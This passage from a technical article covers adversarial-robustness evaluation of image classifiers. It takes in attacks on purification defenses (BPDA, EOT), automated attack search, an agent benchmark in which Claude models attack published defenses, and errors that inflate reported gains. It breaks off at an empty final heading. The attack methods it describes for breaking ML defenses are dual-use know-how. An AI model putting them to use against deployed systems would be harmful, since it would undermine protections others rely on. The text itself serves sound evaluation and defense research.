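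For DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues list 89.06% clean accuracy beside 17.19% under attack. Lee and Kim measured 90.43% clean accuracy for the same network with one purification per image, so the 89.06% probably doesn't come from a control that matches the attack evaluation. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the drop to 17.19% came from the attack.

BPDA's results on DiffPure show how misleading the any-failure rule can be. Only 32.81% of images had all ten labels correct under BPDA. By that rule, BPDA would be slightly stronger than the earlier attack with supposedly exact gradients. But the majority label was still correct on 72.27% of images, so BPDA had made occasional errors more common without changing the usual label on most images.

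The majority-vote results are stronger evidence that the corrected attack works. If an image had a 10% error rate on each purification, a round of ten purifications would produce six or more errors only about once in 7,000 rounds. Over 100 rounds, the chance of breaking that image would be about 1.5%. Random errors at this rate can't explain why the majority was wrong on 60.55% of images under the standard attack.

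Kassis and colleagues propose majority voting as a better way to use purification. On the same labels, its accuracy can't be lower than under the any-failure rule, which requires all ten labels to be correct. The rise from 17.19% to 39.45% is therefore not evidence that voting makes the defense more robust. The right baseline is a single purification under an equally strong attack. Lee and Kim made a similar comparison by combining several purification runs, and found that clean accuracy improved but robust accuracy stayed about the same.

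The rule should depend on how people will use the classifier. A spammer can send the same message many times and needs only one copy to get through, so any failure counts. A website that locks an account after ten failed logins gives the attacker ten tries. If the defense labels each image once and the attacker can't resubmit it, the right measure is average accuracy over many purifications. Using one purification per image gives a noisier estimate of that average.

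Kassis and colleagues lowered majority-vote accuracy on the same network to 3.13% with another attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. This attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ distance, so the result does not measure robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Should the attacker know the random draws?

An attacker who knows the draws in advance can design a different image for each one. This can only lower accuracy:

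$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_{x'}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\xi(x')=y\big]\Big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\Pr_\xi\big[f_\xi(x')=y\big]$$

Suppose a defense chooses between two networks by tossing a coin. One altered image fools only the first network, another fools only the second, and no allowed image fools both. An attacker who knows the result of the toss always succeeds, so accuracy is 0%. Without knowing the result, the attacker succeeds half the time, and more computation can't raise that rate.

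Under the usual threat model, the attacker knows the distribution of the defense's random draws but not the fresh draws themselves. A real system may not make the draw until after the attacker has submitted the image. In that case, a test with known draws gives the attacker information that no real attacker could have, unless the random number generator is predictable or leaks its state.

The argument for revealing the random draws to the attacker is that keeping them secret can hide a defense's weakness. In the coin example, an attacker who may submit the same image ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Kassis and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that any random defense fails given enough queries. A test with known draws also shows whether purification removes adversarial changes or only makes them harder for an attacker to find.

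Liu and Wei divide measured robustness into these two sources:

$$\text{measured robustness}=\text{robustness with known draws}+\text{randomness residual}$$

They count the first term as the real gain and attribute the residual to gradient masking that EOT can't remove. If the 45.83% and 16.8% they cite came from matching tests, the residual would be 29 points, or almost two thirds of the measured robustness.

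Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show why randomness has such a large effect. They purified the same image with different random draws and found an average correlation of only 0.22 between the directions in which it moved. When they kept the draws fixed and varied the input slightly, the correlation was 0.93. The draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the small input changes did. A change to the image that works well for one draw may therefore do little for the next.

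With the random draws fixed, purification brought slightly different versions of an image closer together, reducing their average ℓ2 radius from 1.00 to 0.24. Liu and Wei found that defenses that compress images more also have a larger genuine gain in robustness. Purification can therefore add some robustness even when the attacker knows the draws, although it moves images away from the clean originals.

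The residual shouldn't all be treated as masking, because it contains both slack, which a better attack could remove, and a real advantage from unpredictability, which lasts as long as the attacker can't retry. In the coin example, the residual is 50 points even with a perfect attack. Liu and Wei's formula doesn't separate the two components, so an evaluator should report accuracy with secret draws as the main result and accuracy with known draws beside it. If the second figure is much lower, the claim of robustness depends on keeping the draws secret and limiting the number of tries.

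### Defenses that adapt at test time

Purification is a type of adaptive test-time defense, which does extra computation on each input, such as optimising the image or the network, before giving a label. The term is unrelated to adaptive attacks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined these defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses* (2022). Nie and colleagues followed its checklist when they added the oblivious attack and Square Attack to their results, and Lee and Kim describe their advice as a version of its recommendations for diffusion models.

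Such a defense should be compared with the same classifier without the extra computation. Lee and Kim did this for the stable neural ODE, using a different base network from the one on the RobustBench leaderboard. Under AutoAttack, their base network alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding the neural ODE block appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but when they differentiated through the solver directly, accuracy was only 49.28%, lower than without the block. The leaderboard's figures for this defense show a similar reversal.

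Kang and colleagues note that their recomputation method works for any long chain of discrete steps, so it can also handle defenses that optimise an image. If each step of the defense follows a gradient, the attacker needs second derivatives, as with guided purification. The test-time defense of Ma and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet is a good candidate for such an attack, because AutoAttack was less effective against it than FGSM.

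A high AutoAttack score for a randomised network calls for the same caution. One stochastic winner-takes-all network has a public score of 82.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, almost nine points above the best entry on RobustBench. The network randomly picks one winner from each small group of neurons, with stronger neurons more likely to win, and sets the others' outputs to zero. This random choice makes gradients noisy and can block them, so an attack may need both EOT and a smooth substitute for the choice of winner.

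AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robustness by more than 16 points, even with surrogate gradients and 20 draws per step. Without an adaptive result, the 82.6% is only an upper bound and could be far too high. A useful first test would run PGD with 20, 100 and 400 draws per step on about a hundred images, using the smooth substitute only to compute gradients. It would then classify each final image and its clean version many times with the original network.

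## Automating adaptive attacks

Adaptively attacking each new defense takes an expert's time, and few experts have much reason to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defense publishable, so attack papers tend to target eight or more at once. They count just over thirty published defenses that later work broke, while their literature search found 1,652 papers that may propose a defense. The result of an adaptive attack also depends on the attacker's skill. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, most of which had already survived an adaptive attack by their inventors.

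Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Other researchers have since tried to automate them, first by searching over combinations of known techniques and later by assigning the whole task to a language model.

### Searching over known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, start from the observation that hand-built attacks keep reusing the same parts. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A³, can read every operation that the defended model performs on an image, but it knows nothing about how the model was trained. It searches over three things:

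- the copy of the network that supplies the gradients, from which the tool can remove a layer if the layer's input and output have the same size, or in which it can apply BPDA to a step
- the attack and its settings, with a choice of eight attacks that includes PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack
- the loss, which can be targeted or untargeted, use logits or probabilities, or match the logits of a clean image from another class

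For BPDA, the tool tries the identity function and two small networks that it trains to imitate the step that blocks gradients. On thermometer encoding, with perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy under 50-step APGD was 18.5% with the identity function and 3.7% with the larger network. On JPEG compression, the identity function worked best because the trained networks overfitted.

A³ chooses the copy of the network first. Using APGD as a trial attack, it tries BPDA at every possible place, then the removal of every removable layer, and keeps the version that gives the best result. It then looks for the best attack on that copy, but always tests the attacked images on the original defense. The score of an attack a on n images is

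$$\mathrm{score}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_i-\lambda\,\ell_i\big)$$

where cᵢ is 1 if the attack fools the defense on image i and 0 if it doesn't, ℓᵢ is a cross-entropy loss and λ is a weight. The loss only breaks ties, which are common when n is small. The formula subtracts it, although a higher cross-entropy loss normally means that an attack is closer to succeeding, so anyone rewriting the search should check the sign in the released code.

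Testing every candidate on the full test set would take too long. A³ tries 64 candidates on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400, for a total of 11,200 attacked images instead of 640,000. It uses a statistical model, based on the scores so far, to choose which settings to try next. After finding the best attack, A³ sets aside the images that this attack breaks and searches for a second attack on the rest, then a third.

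### How A³ compared with AutoAttack

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models, adding BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. A³ lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack on 10 of the models and did about as well on the other 14.

One of those ten counts only because of an extra run. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network at 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and A³ left 63.56%, so each result seemed to confirm the other. Yao and colleagues then raised the time limit for each attack from at most three seconds per image to 30, and accuracy fell to 17.70%. The longer search and attack took almost 64 hours on one GPU, compared with 2.6 hours for AutoAttack.

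On five leading models from RobustBench, A³ beat AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points, and on one it was 0.02 points worse. These models differ from standard adversarially trained ones mainly in their training procedure, so AutoAttack may have left little to find. But every attack A³ found for them was a variant of APGD, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques in the search space also limit the result.

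They report that the attacks A³ finds typically run twice as fast as AutoAttack when the two are about equally strong, not counting the time spent searching for them. With the search included, A³ took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 models. On the most robust of the five RobustBench models, for example, the search took 761 minutes and the attack 226, a total of 987 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack.

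Comparing A³ with hand-built attacks is a harder test. The table gives accuracy in percent for three defenses where the hand-built attack used a technique that A³ lacked. Confidence-calibrated training teaches a network to assign low confidence to attacked images so that it can reject them.

| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
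| Confidence-calibrated training, 0.03 | 77.64 | 26.87 | 31.6 |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", 8/255 | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

Estimating the slope of the loss from random points broke the defense in the first row, but Yao and colleagues had deliberately removed that technique. In the second, A³ found a loss with much the same aim as the inventors' attack, but it needed a sequence of eight attacks to beat it. With the usual three, A³ reached only 39.54%. In the third, A³ succeeded with a weak version of PGD, which did not make the network confident enough to trigger the detector.

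A³ gives repeatable results, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three runs, so it reduces the dependence on the evaluator's skill. It is less clear whether it can handle a truly new defense, because Yao and colleagues took its building blocks from published attacks, and such attacks had already broken several of the 24 defenses. They expect experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack and adding them to the search space.

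### AutoAdvExBench

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. In principle it could do everything an expert does, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of techniques. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents attack 75 implementations of defenses.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues began with 612,495 preprints. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, and a language model picked out the 1,652 that might propose defenses. The researchers then selected by hand 211 papers with public code and clearly different methods. They left out most variants of adversarial training because an attack on one would probably work on the others. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions.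 The remaining 46 papers provided 51 implementations.

The other 24 defenses come from a Google self-study course on evaluating robustness. They are also from the literature, but were rewritten for the course to be short and easy to analyse.

For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working implementation that labels images, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent can use unlimited computation and make any number of attempts. In early experiments, giving agents the paper didn't help and sometimes made them do worse.

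Carlini and colleagues prefer to report robust accuracy for every defense, but their headline figure is the share of defenses that the agent breaks. A defense counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. A defense that really is robust can stay above this threshold even under the best attack. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half of its clean accuracy of 87.14%, so AutoAttack doesn't break it. AutoAdvExBench includes several adversarially trained networks, so even a flawless attacker would score well below 100%.

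Language models that were simply asked for an attack broke none of the defenses, even with eight attempts per defense. General-purpose coding agents did little better. The researchers then built an agent that works in four steps, much as a person would. It writes a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities, makes that function differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends FGSM to a multi-step attack.

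The table shows the share of defenses broken in 2025 with three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The figures for Opus 4 and the combination come from the later version of the paper, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML.

| Agent | Exercises (24) | Real defenses (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
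| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate. The text of the earlier version gives six defenses out of 51, which is 12%, while a caption gives nine.

There appear to be no published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026. The researchers' public log of attack attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success rates against real defenses more than doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, so the 2025 figures probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an agent designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but these attacks targeted language models, not image classifiers.

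### Why real defenses were harder

The exercises and the real defenses use similar ideas, so Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the code. In a research project, the relevant part may be surrounded by a thousand lines unrelated to the attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent wrote a working function for 31 of the 51 real defenses, made 22 differentiable, and succeeded with an FGSM attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had a usable gradient.

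Many defenses alter the image in ordinary Python code, which the agent struggled to convert. For some randomised defenses, it wrote a correct function but rejected it because the outputs didn't exactly match those of the original. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rises from 11 in 51 to 11 in 35, or 31%.

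Other failures had more to do with understanding the attack. In one case, the agent got around a non-differentiable step by writing a gradient equal to the sum of the input pixels, which is nonzero but contains no information about how to fool the classifier. When a defense masked its gradients so that a multi-step attack failed, the agent never found the right fix. Finding such fixes is the main skill that an adaptive attack requires.

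It is less clear why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than its predecessor on real defenses but worse on exercises. With only 24 exercises, the drop from 18 successes to 13 could be chance. The agent's design also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded less often when a second model, o3-mini, advised it after every five actions. An evaluator who uses an agent still depends on the skill of whoever built it.

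Some agents' training data may also have included the answers, because published papers had already broken several of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues weren't very worried about this, noting that success rates were low and that agents hardly improved even when given the attack paper. Both arguments depend on the models being weak, so they are less convincing for newer models. A fair test of a current agent would use defenses published after its training data ends.

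### What a success or a failure shows

Anyone can verify that an agent's attack succeeded, without trusting the agent, by running a separate script on the saved images, as Zhang and colleagues did with their own attack. The check takes seconds or minutes for most defenses. Because the agent can write files and run code, the script should load a copy of the defense that the agent has never been able to edit.

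A failed attack is much harder to interpret. Only one of the agents in the 2025 results returned images for "ensemble everything everywhere", and those images lowered the defense's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to about 11%. The purification defense ADP was slightly more accurate on the images two agents returned than on clean images, while Lee and Kim had measured 33.48% accuracy under attack. The benchmark's copies of these defenses may differ from the versions those researchers attacked, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 50 points or more.

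Suppose that 90% of new defenses can be broken, and that an agent breaks 37% of those. If it fails on a particular defense, the probability that the defense can be broken is still

$$\frac{0.9\times0.63}{0.9\times0.63+0.1}\approx 85\%$$

The failure has lowered it by only five points. Even an agent that broke 90% of the breakable defenses would leave it at 47%.

The agent's log can help an evaluator interpret a failure. If the agent never got the defense to run, its failure is not evidence about robustness. If it ran a multi-step attack, the evaluator can check that attack like any other, for example by raising the perturbation limit or planting an adversarial example with the binarisation test.

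Attempts are also cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the earlier version of the benchmark, depending on the model. Different agents also break different defenses. Between them, the agents broke 14 of the 51 real defenses, while the best single agent broke only 11. An evaluator can therefore run several agents and combine their results, image by image, with those of AutoAttack and any hand-built attack.

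## Judging a reported gain

A paper that proposes a defense usually reports a gain of a few points over a baseline under the same attack. Both scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the difference between them does not bound the true gain, which can be larger, smaller or negative.

### True gain and slack

Let R be a model's true robust accuracy and s the slack that an attack leaves. The measured accuracy is M = R + s. Subtracting the baseline (b) from the defended model (d) gives

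$$M_d-M_b=(R_d-R_b)+(s_d-s_b)$$

The measured gain is the true gain plus the slack on the defended model minus the slack on the baseline, so it is too high when the attack leaves more slack on the defended model.

| Situation | Baseline (true + slack) | Defended (true + slack) | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack suits only the baseline | 50 + 1 | 50 + 4 | 0 | 3 |
| The attack is equally weak on both | 50 + 4 | 52 + 4 | 2 | 2 |
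| The evaluator tuned the attack only to the defense | 50 + 4 | 52 + 1 | 2 | −1 |

The slack can differ between the two models even when both are tested with the same attack and settings. The baseline is usually an ordinary adversarially trained network, on which AutoAttack works well, while the new component may interfere with gradients. The first row is therefore the most common problem. The third row can arise when an evaluator spends weeks on an attack for the defense and then runs a quick PGD on the baseline.

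Proving a gain requires a lower bound on the defended model's robust accuracy, such as a certificate. If a certificate covers a share C of the test images, the true gain is at least C − M_b. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this rarely helps, because certified accuracy is low. The one certified network on the RobustBench list has 32.24%, below the 44.04% that AutoAttack measures for plain adversarial training. For most defenses, the reader has to estimate the slack from indirect evidence, the best of which is the result of running a better attack.

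### How MeanSparse's gain disappeared

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already been through adversarial training. For each channel of a layer, it stores the average activation μ and a threshold τ, set in proportion to how much the channel normally varies. It then replaces each activation a by

$$\mathrm{MS}(a)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\tau\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

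The inventors argue that small variations around the average matter little for classification but can be exploited by an attacker. With μ = 2 and τ = 0.5, an attacker who moves an activation from 2.1 to 2.4 does not change the output, which stays at 2.

The same operation can mislead a gradient attack. Its derivative is zero within τ of the average, so no gradient passes back through those activations, even though pushing one from 2.4 to 2.6 would make the output jump from 2 to 2.6. BPDA restores a gradient by treating the operation as the identity function on the backward pass.

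RobustBench lists MeanSparse on two CIFAR-10 networks and one CIFAR-100 network. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for all three, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base network | Base, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA | First gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
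| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 | +2.11 | −0.42 |

The better attack lowered the measured robust accuracy by 2.18, 3.14 and 2.53 points, more than the apparent gain each time. In the second row, the base network ranks fourth on the CIFAR-10 list and the version with MeanSparse ranks seventh.

The stronger attack was run only on the defended networks, so the comparison could resemble the third row of the earlier table. By the formula, MeanSparse still helps the first network if the base has over 0.61 points more slack than the defended version, which is possible but unlikely. BPDA changes nothing on a network without the operation, and AutoAttack already includes both forms of APGD. On the CIFAR-100 base network, the MALT attack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, or one image. The automated search of Yao and colleagues lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than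 AutoAttack on five leading RobustBench models. The second network would need more than two points of slack, which is even less likely.

For many other entries, RobustBench's notes attribute the lowest figure to the original evaluation. For MeanSparse they mention only the attack, so the attack probably came from someone other than the inventors. MeanSparse lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.09 points on these three networks, but there is no longer evidence that it helps.

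Slack can also come from an ordinary programming mistake. Carlini (2024), in *fixing 1 line of code breaks Sabre*, examines a defense accepted at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. The original evaluation had clear signs of gradient masking, which Carlini traced to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line lowered robust accuracy to 0%. The inventors responded by adding a component that their paper hadn't described, but this fix contained a second bug. Changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline's. They changed the defense again, and Carlini lowered its robust accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack.

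### What makes a defense look weaker than it is

Slack is guaranteed to be zero or positive only if the attack stays within the threat model and the evaluator counts its successes correctly. Mistakes in either can push measured accuracy below true robust accuracy. Such mistakes are unfair to the defense being measured, and they inflate the gain if they affect only the baseline.

#### Perturbations beyond the limit

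The best-documented case is the first report on "ensemble everything everywhere", by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr. Their attack ran in several stages, each starting from the previous stage's output. The code measured the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 from that starting image instead of the original. On a 0–255 scale, a colour value of 100 could rise to 108 in the first stage, 116 in the second and 124 in the third, while each stage appeared to respect the limit. After k stages, the change could reach k·8/255.

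Some perturbations were about 80/255, ten times the allowed size. An attack of that size provides almost no evidence about robustness at 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues would reach zero accuracy at about 16/255 if its accuracy kept falling at the average rate measured up to 8/255.

Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected the report and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The defense still failed under the corrected attack, but the original evidence of its failure was invalid.

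The separate checking script that they now recommend catches this bug if it measures each saved image against the original from the dataset. It should share no code with the attack, since shared code could repeat the wrong reference point. In PyTorch, with colour values between 0 and 1, the main check is one line:

`assert (x_saved - x_original).abs().max() <= 8/255 + 1e-6`

The small allowance covers floating-point rounding error. If an image fails the check, the evaluator can project it back to the limit and run the defense on it again. The attack counts as a success on that image only if the defense still misclassifies it.

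#### Invalid colour values

An attack that doesn't clip colour values to the valid range also makes a defense look weaker than it is. The problem is most likely on images with large white or black areas, where the attack has the most room to push values out of range. The checking script should therefore also test that every value lies between 0 and 1.

#### The wrong network mode

Machine-learning libraries run a network differently during training. For example, dropout switches neurons off at random, and batch normalisation depends on the current batch. If an evaluator forgets to switch to evaluation mode, the network may make errors unrelated to the attack. The mistake can also inflate measured robustness. In one evaluation that Zimmermann and colleagues repaired, a network in training mode had looked far more robust than it was.

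Measuring clean accuracy with the checking script is a good test of its setup. If a network has 85% clean accuracy in evaluation mode but the script measures 80%, up to five points of the drop under attack could come from the setup. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` selects evaluation mode, but the evaluator should confirm that no later code switches the network back to training mode.

#### Random errors counted as successes

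A randomised defense sometimes mislabels a clean image, and a strict success rule can count those errors as successful attacks. Standard evaluations skip images that the defense gets wrong before the attack starts, because a deterministic network would get them wrong again, but a randomised defense might get them right on another try. The original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" also skipped these images, while Zhang and colleagues attacked every image.

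If the evaluator skips attacking images that the defense misclassifies on the first clean run, the effect on robust accuracy depends on how the skipped images are counted. If the defense labels an image correctly on 90% of clean runs and on 60% of runs under the best attack, that image should contribute 0.60 to robust accuracy. If the evaluator counts the image as broken when it is skipped, it contributes 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 on average, which makes the defense look weaker than it is. If the evaluator instead classifies the unmodified image again at the end, it contributes 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.63 on average, which makes the defense look stronger than it is.

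### Why clean accuracy belongs beside robust accuracy

Many defenses gain robustness by giving up some accuracy on unmodified images. An extreme example is a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat". No attack can lower its accuracy, but it is useless because its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

Two WideResNet-28-10 networks on RobustBench have almost the same robust accuracy, 63.89% and 63.38%. Their clean accuracies are 93.69% and 87.50%, so the second makes about twice as many errors on clean images. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, and the attack success rates, 31.8% and 27.6%, would make the second network look better.

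Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the images that a classifier receives. Its overall accuracy is then at least

$$(1-q)\cdot\text{clean accuracy}+q\cdot\text{robust accuracy}$$

If a defense lowers clean accuracy by 6 points and raises robust accuracy by 6 points, overall accuracy on a mix of clean and attacked images improves only when the attacker alters more than half the images. If it lowers clean accuracy by 1 point and raises robust accuracy by 3, the break-even share is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter.

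Papers on robustness usually report clean accuracy but compare it with that of other robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models, trained without adversarial examples. The table gives the average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Versus best ordinary model | Versus ordinary model of similar architecture |
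|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The most robust models lose less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.85 points on clean images. The largest gap on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, 54.77 points, belongs to the small network trained for certification, which classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Bunzel doesn't cover Tiny-ImageNet, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that the loss can be much larger with more than ten classes.

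The last column is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training than the column before it, because the best ordinary models use quite different networks. It is still approximate. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. The reference accuracies also depend on the training recipe. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the one on RobustBench has 94.78%. Many of the robust models were also trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary models did not have, so the column combines the effect of adversarial training with the benefit of extra data.

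VanillaBench takes its robust accuracies from AutoAttack alone. Bunzel therefore names the larger MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, although it ranks second when the attack uses BPDA.

Researchers who propose a defense can avoid most of these problems by training one more network with the same architecture and data but without adversarial training.

### Reading one paper's results

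Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report that their activation module improves results on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and they give enough detail to examine the gains, so the module is a good case for practice. They call it A3, but it is unrelated to the attack tool A³.

The module sits near the end of the network. For each image it selects some of the layer's channels and compares their total activation a₂ with the total a₁ of all channels:

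$$f=\frac{\ln(1+a_2)}{\ln(1+a_1)}$$

The module multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. With a₁ = 1,000 and a₂ = 100, f is 0.67, so the selected channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two thirds. During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the same signals. One extra loss penalises the network if the weakened signals from an attacked image give a worse prediction than the amplified ones. A second trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images.

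The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, without and with the module, at 8/255. C&W is a 30-step attack with the CW loss. "Worst of five" counts an image as robust only if the network labels it correctly in all five rows above.

| Test | CIFAR-10 baseline | With module | Gain | Tiny-ImageNet baseline | With module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.04 | 84.37 | −0.67 | 50.33 | 51.10 | +0.77 |
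| FGSM | 56.96 | 62.43 | +5.47 | 23.83 | 25.46 | +1.63 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12 | 58.66 | +9.54 | 20.34 | 22.97 | +2.63 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51 | 57.01 | +9.50 | 19.91 | 22.02 | +2.11 |
| C&W | 48.19 | 52.33 | +4.14 | 18.96 | 21.32 | +2.36 |
| Worst of five | 46.05 | 51.04 | +4.99 | 17.49 | 19.78 | +2.29 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 47.28 | +3.00 | 16.42 | 18.25 | +1.83 |

**Clean accuracy.** The module lowers clean accuracy by 0.67 points on CIFAR-10. If the AutoAttack gain of 3.00 points is real, the module raises average accuracy when an attacker alters more than about 18% of the images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the module improves both clean and robust accuracy for this network, but the larger WideResNet-34-10 loses 0.86 points of clean accuracy and gains 1.64 points of robust accuracy.

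FGSM is a weaker attack than PGD on both networks, as expected. The gain measured with PGD is the largest in the table, about 9.5 points on CIFAR-10, and it hardly changes when PGD runs for 100 steps instead of 20. A reader who saw only these rows would think the gain is stable.

Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to C&W cuts the reported gain by more than half. C&W is slightly weaker than 100-step PGD against the baseline but 4.68 points stronger against the network with the module, so cross-entropy seems to be a poor loss for attacking that network.

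Excessive confidence, the usual cause, doesn't fit here because the module lowered average confidence under 100-step PGD, from 63.77% to 43.78% in wrong answers and from 80.66% to 60.87% in correct ones. The network may instead be spreading its probability over many wrong classes. This would also spread the cross-entropy gradient across those classes, while the CW loss concentrates on the wrong class with the highest score.

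**AutoAttack.** The gain falls again, to 3.00 points. From 20-step PGD to AutoAttack, the baseline loses 4.84 points and the network with the module loses 11.38. The 6.54-point difference is extra slack on the defended model and accounts for more than two thirds of the gain under PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet the extra slack is only 0.80 points, so the module may interfere less with attacks there.

#### Training or module?

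Gonçalves and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the module, then tested it with the module switched off. This separates the effect of training from that of the module.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Trained with the module, module off | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained with the module, module on | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Training accounts for 2.44 of the 3.00 points gained under AutoAttack, and switching the module on adds the other 0.56. Under PGD, switching it on adds 7.10 points. A component that mostly obstructs PGD would likely produce this pattern. Better attacks on MeanSparse removed two to three points, and a similar correction here would turn the module's contribution into a loss. The 2.44 points from training are more credible because the network with the module off is an ordinary ResNet-18.

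Gonçalves and colleagues' comparison of scaling formulas supports the same conclusion. Across eight variants of f, accuracy ranges from 51.50% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 46.13% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Two of the variants differ by 5.43 percentage points under PGD and by 0.02 under AutoAttack. The paper concludes that the logarithmic formula is significantly better than the others, which is true under PGD but doubtful under AutoAttack.

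#### The other rows

The paper repeats the comparison with two other forms of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and with the WideResNet-34-10. The AutoAttack gain is positive in all twelve combinations, ranging from 1.41 to 3.44 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.87 to 2.93 on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper gives no results for repeated seeds, but lucky starting weights alone are unlikely to explain twelve positive gains. Extra slack is still a possible explanation, because it would favour the module every time.

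Gonçalves and colleagues also state that their module has the highest AutoAttack score under all three training methods, but their Tiny-ImageNet results for the WideResNet-34-10 contradict this. EMFF, a module that combines features from several layers, scores higher than theirs with TRADES (19.99% against 19.07%) and with MART (21.35% against 20.69%).

Another row contains a probable copying error. For RiFT, a competing method, the seven CIFAR-10 figures for the WideResNet-34-10 are identical to the second decimal under TRADES and MART. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to agree that closely. The error doesn't affect the gain over the baseline, but one of the comparisons with RiFT must be wrong.

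The baseline looks weak. Its 44.28% is only about one point above an 18-layer network on RobustBench that used fast single-step adversarial training (43.21%). A ResNet-18 on RobustBench with better data augmentation and no extra data reaches 52.48%, about five points more than the network with the module. The setup section gives no rule for choosing a checkpoint, so robust overfitting may have lowered the baseline. It also doesn't mention a separate set of images for choosing the module's settings. If Gonçalves and colleagues chose them on the CIFAR-10 test images, the CIFAR-10 gain is somewhat too high.

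#### The missing attack

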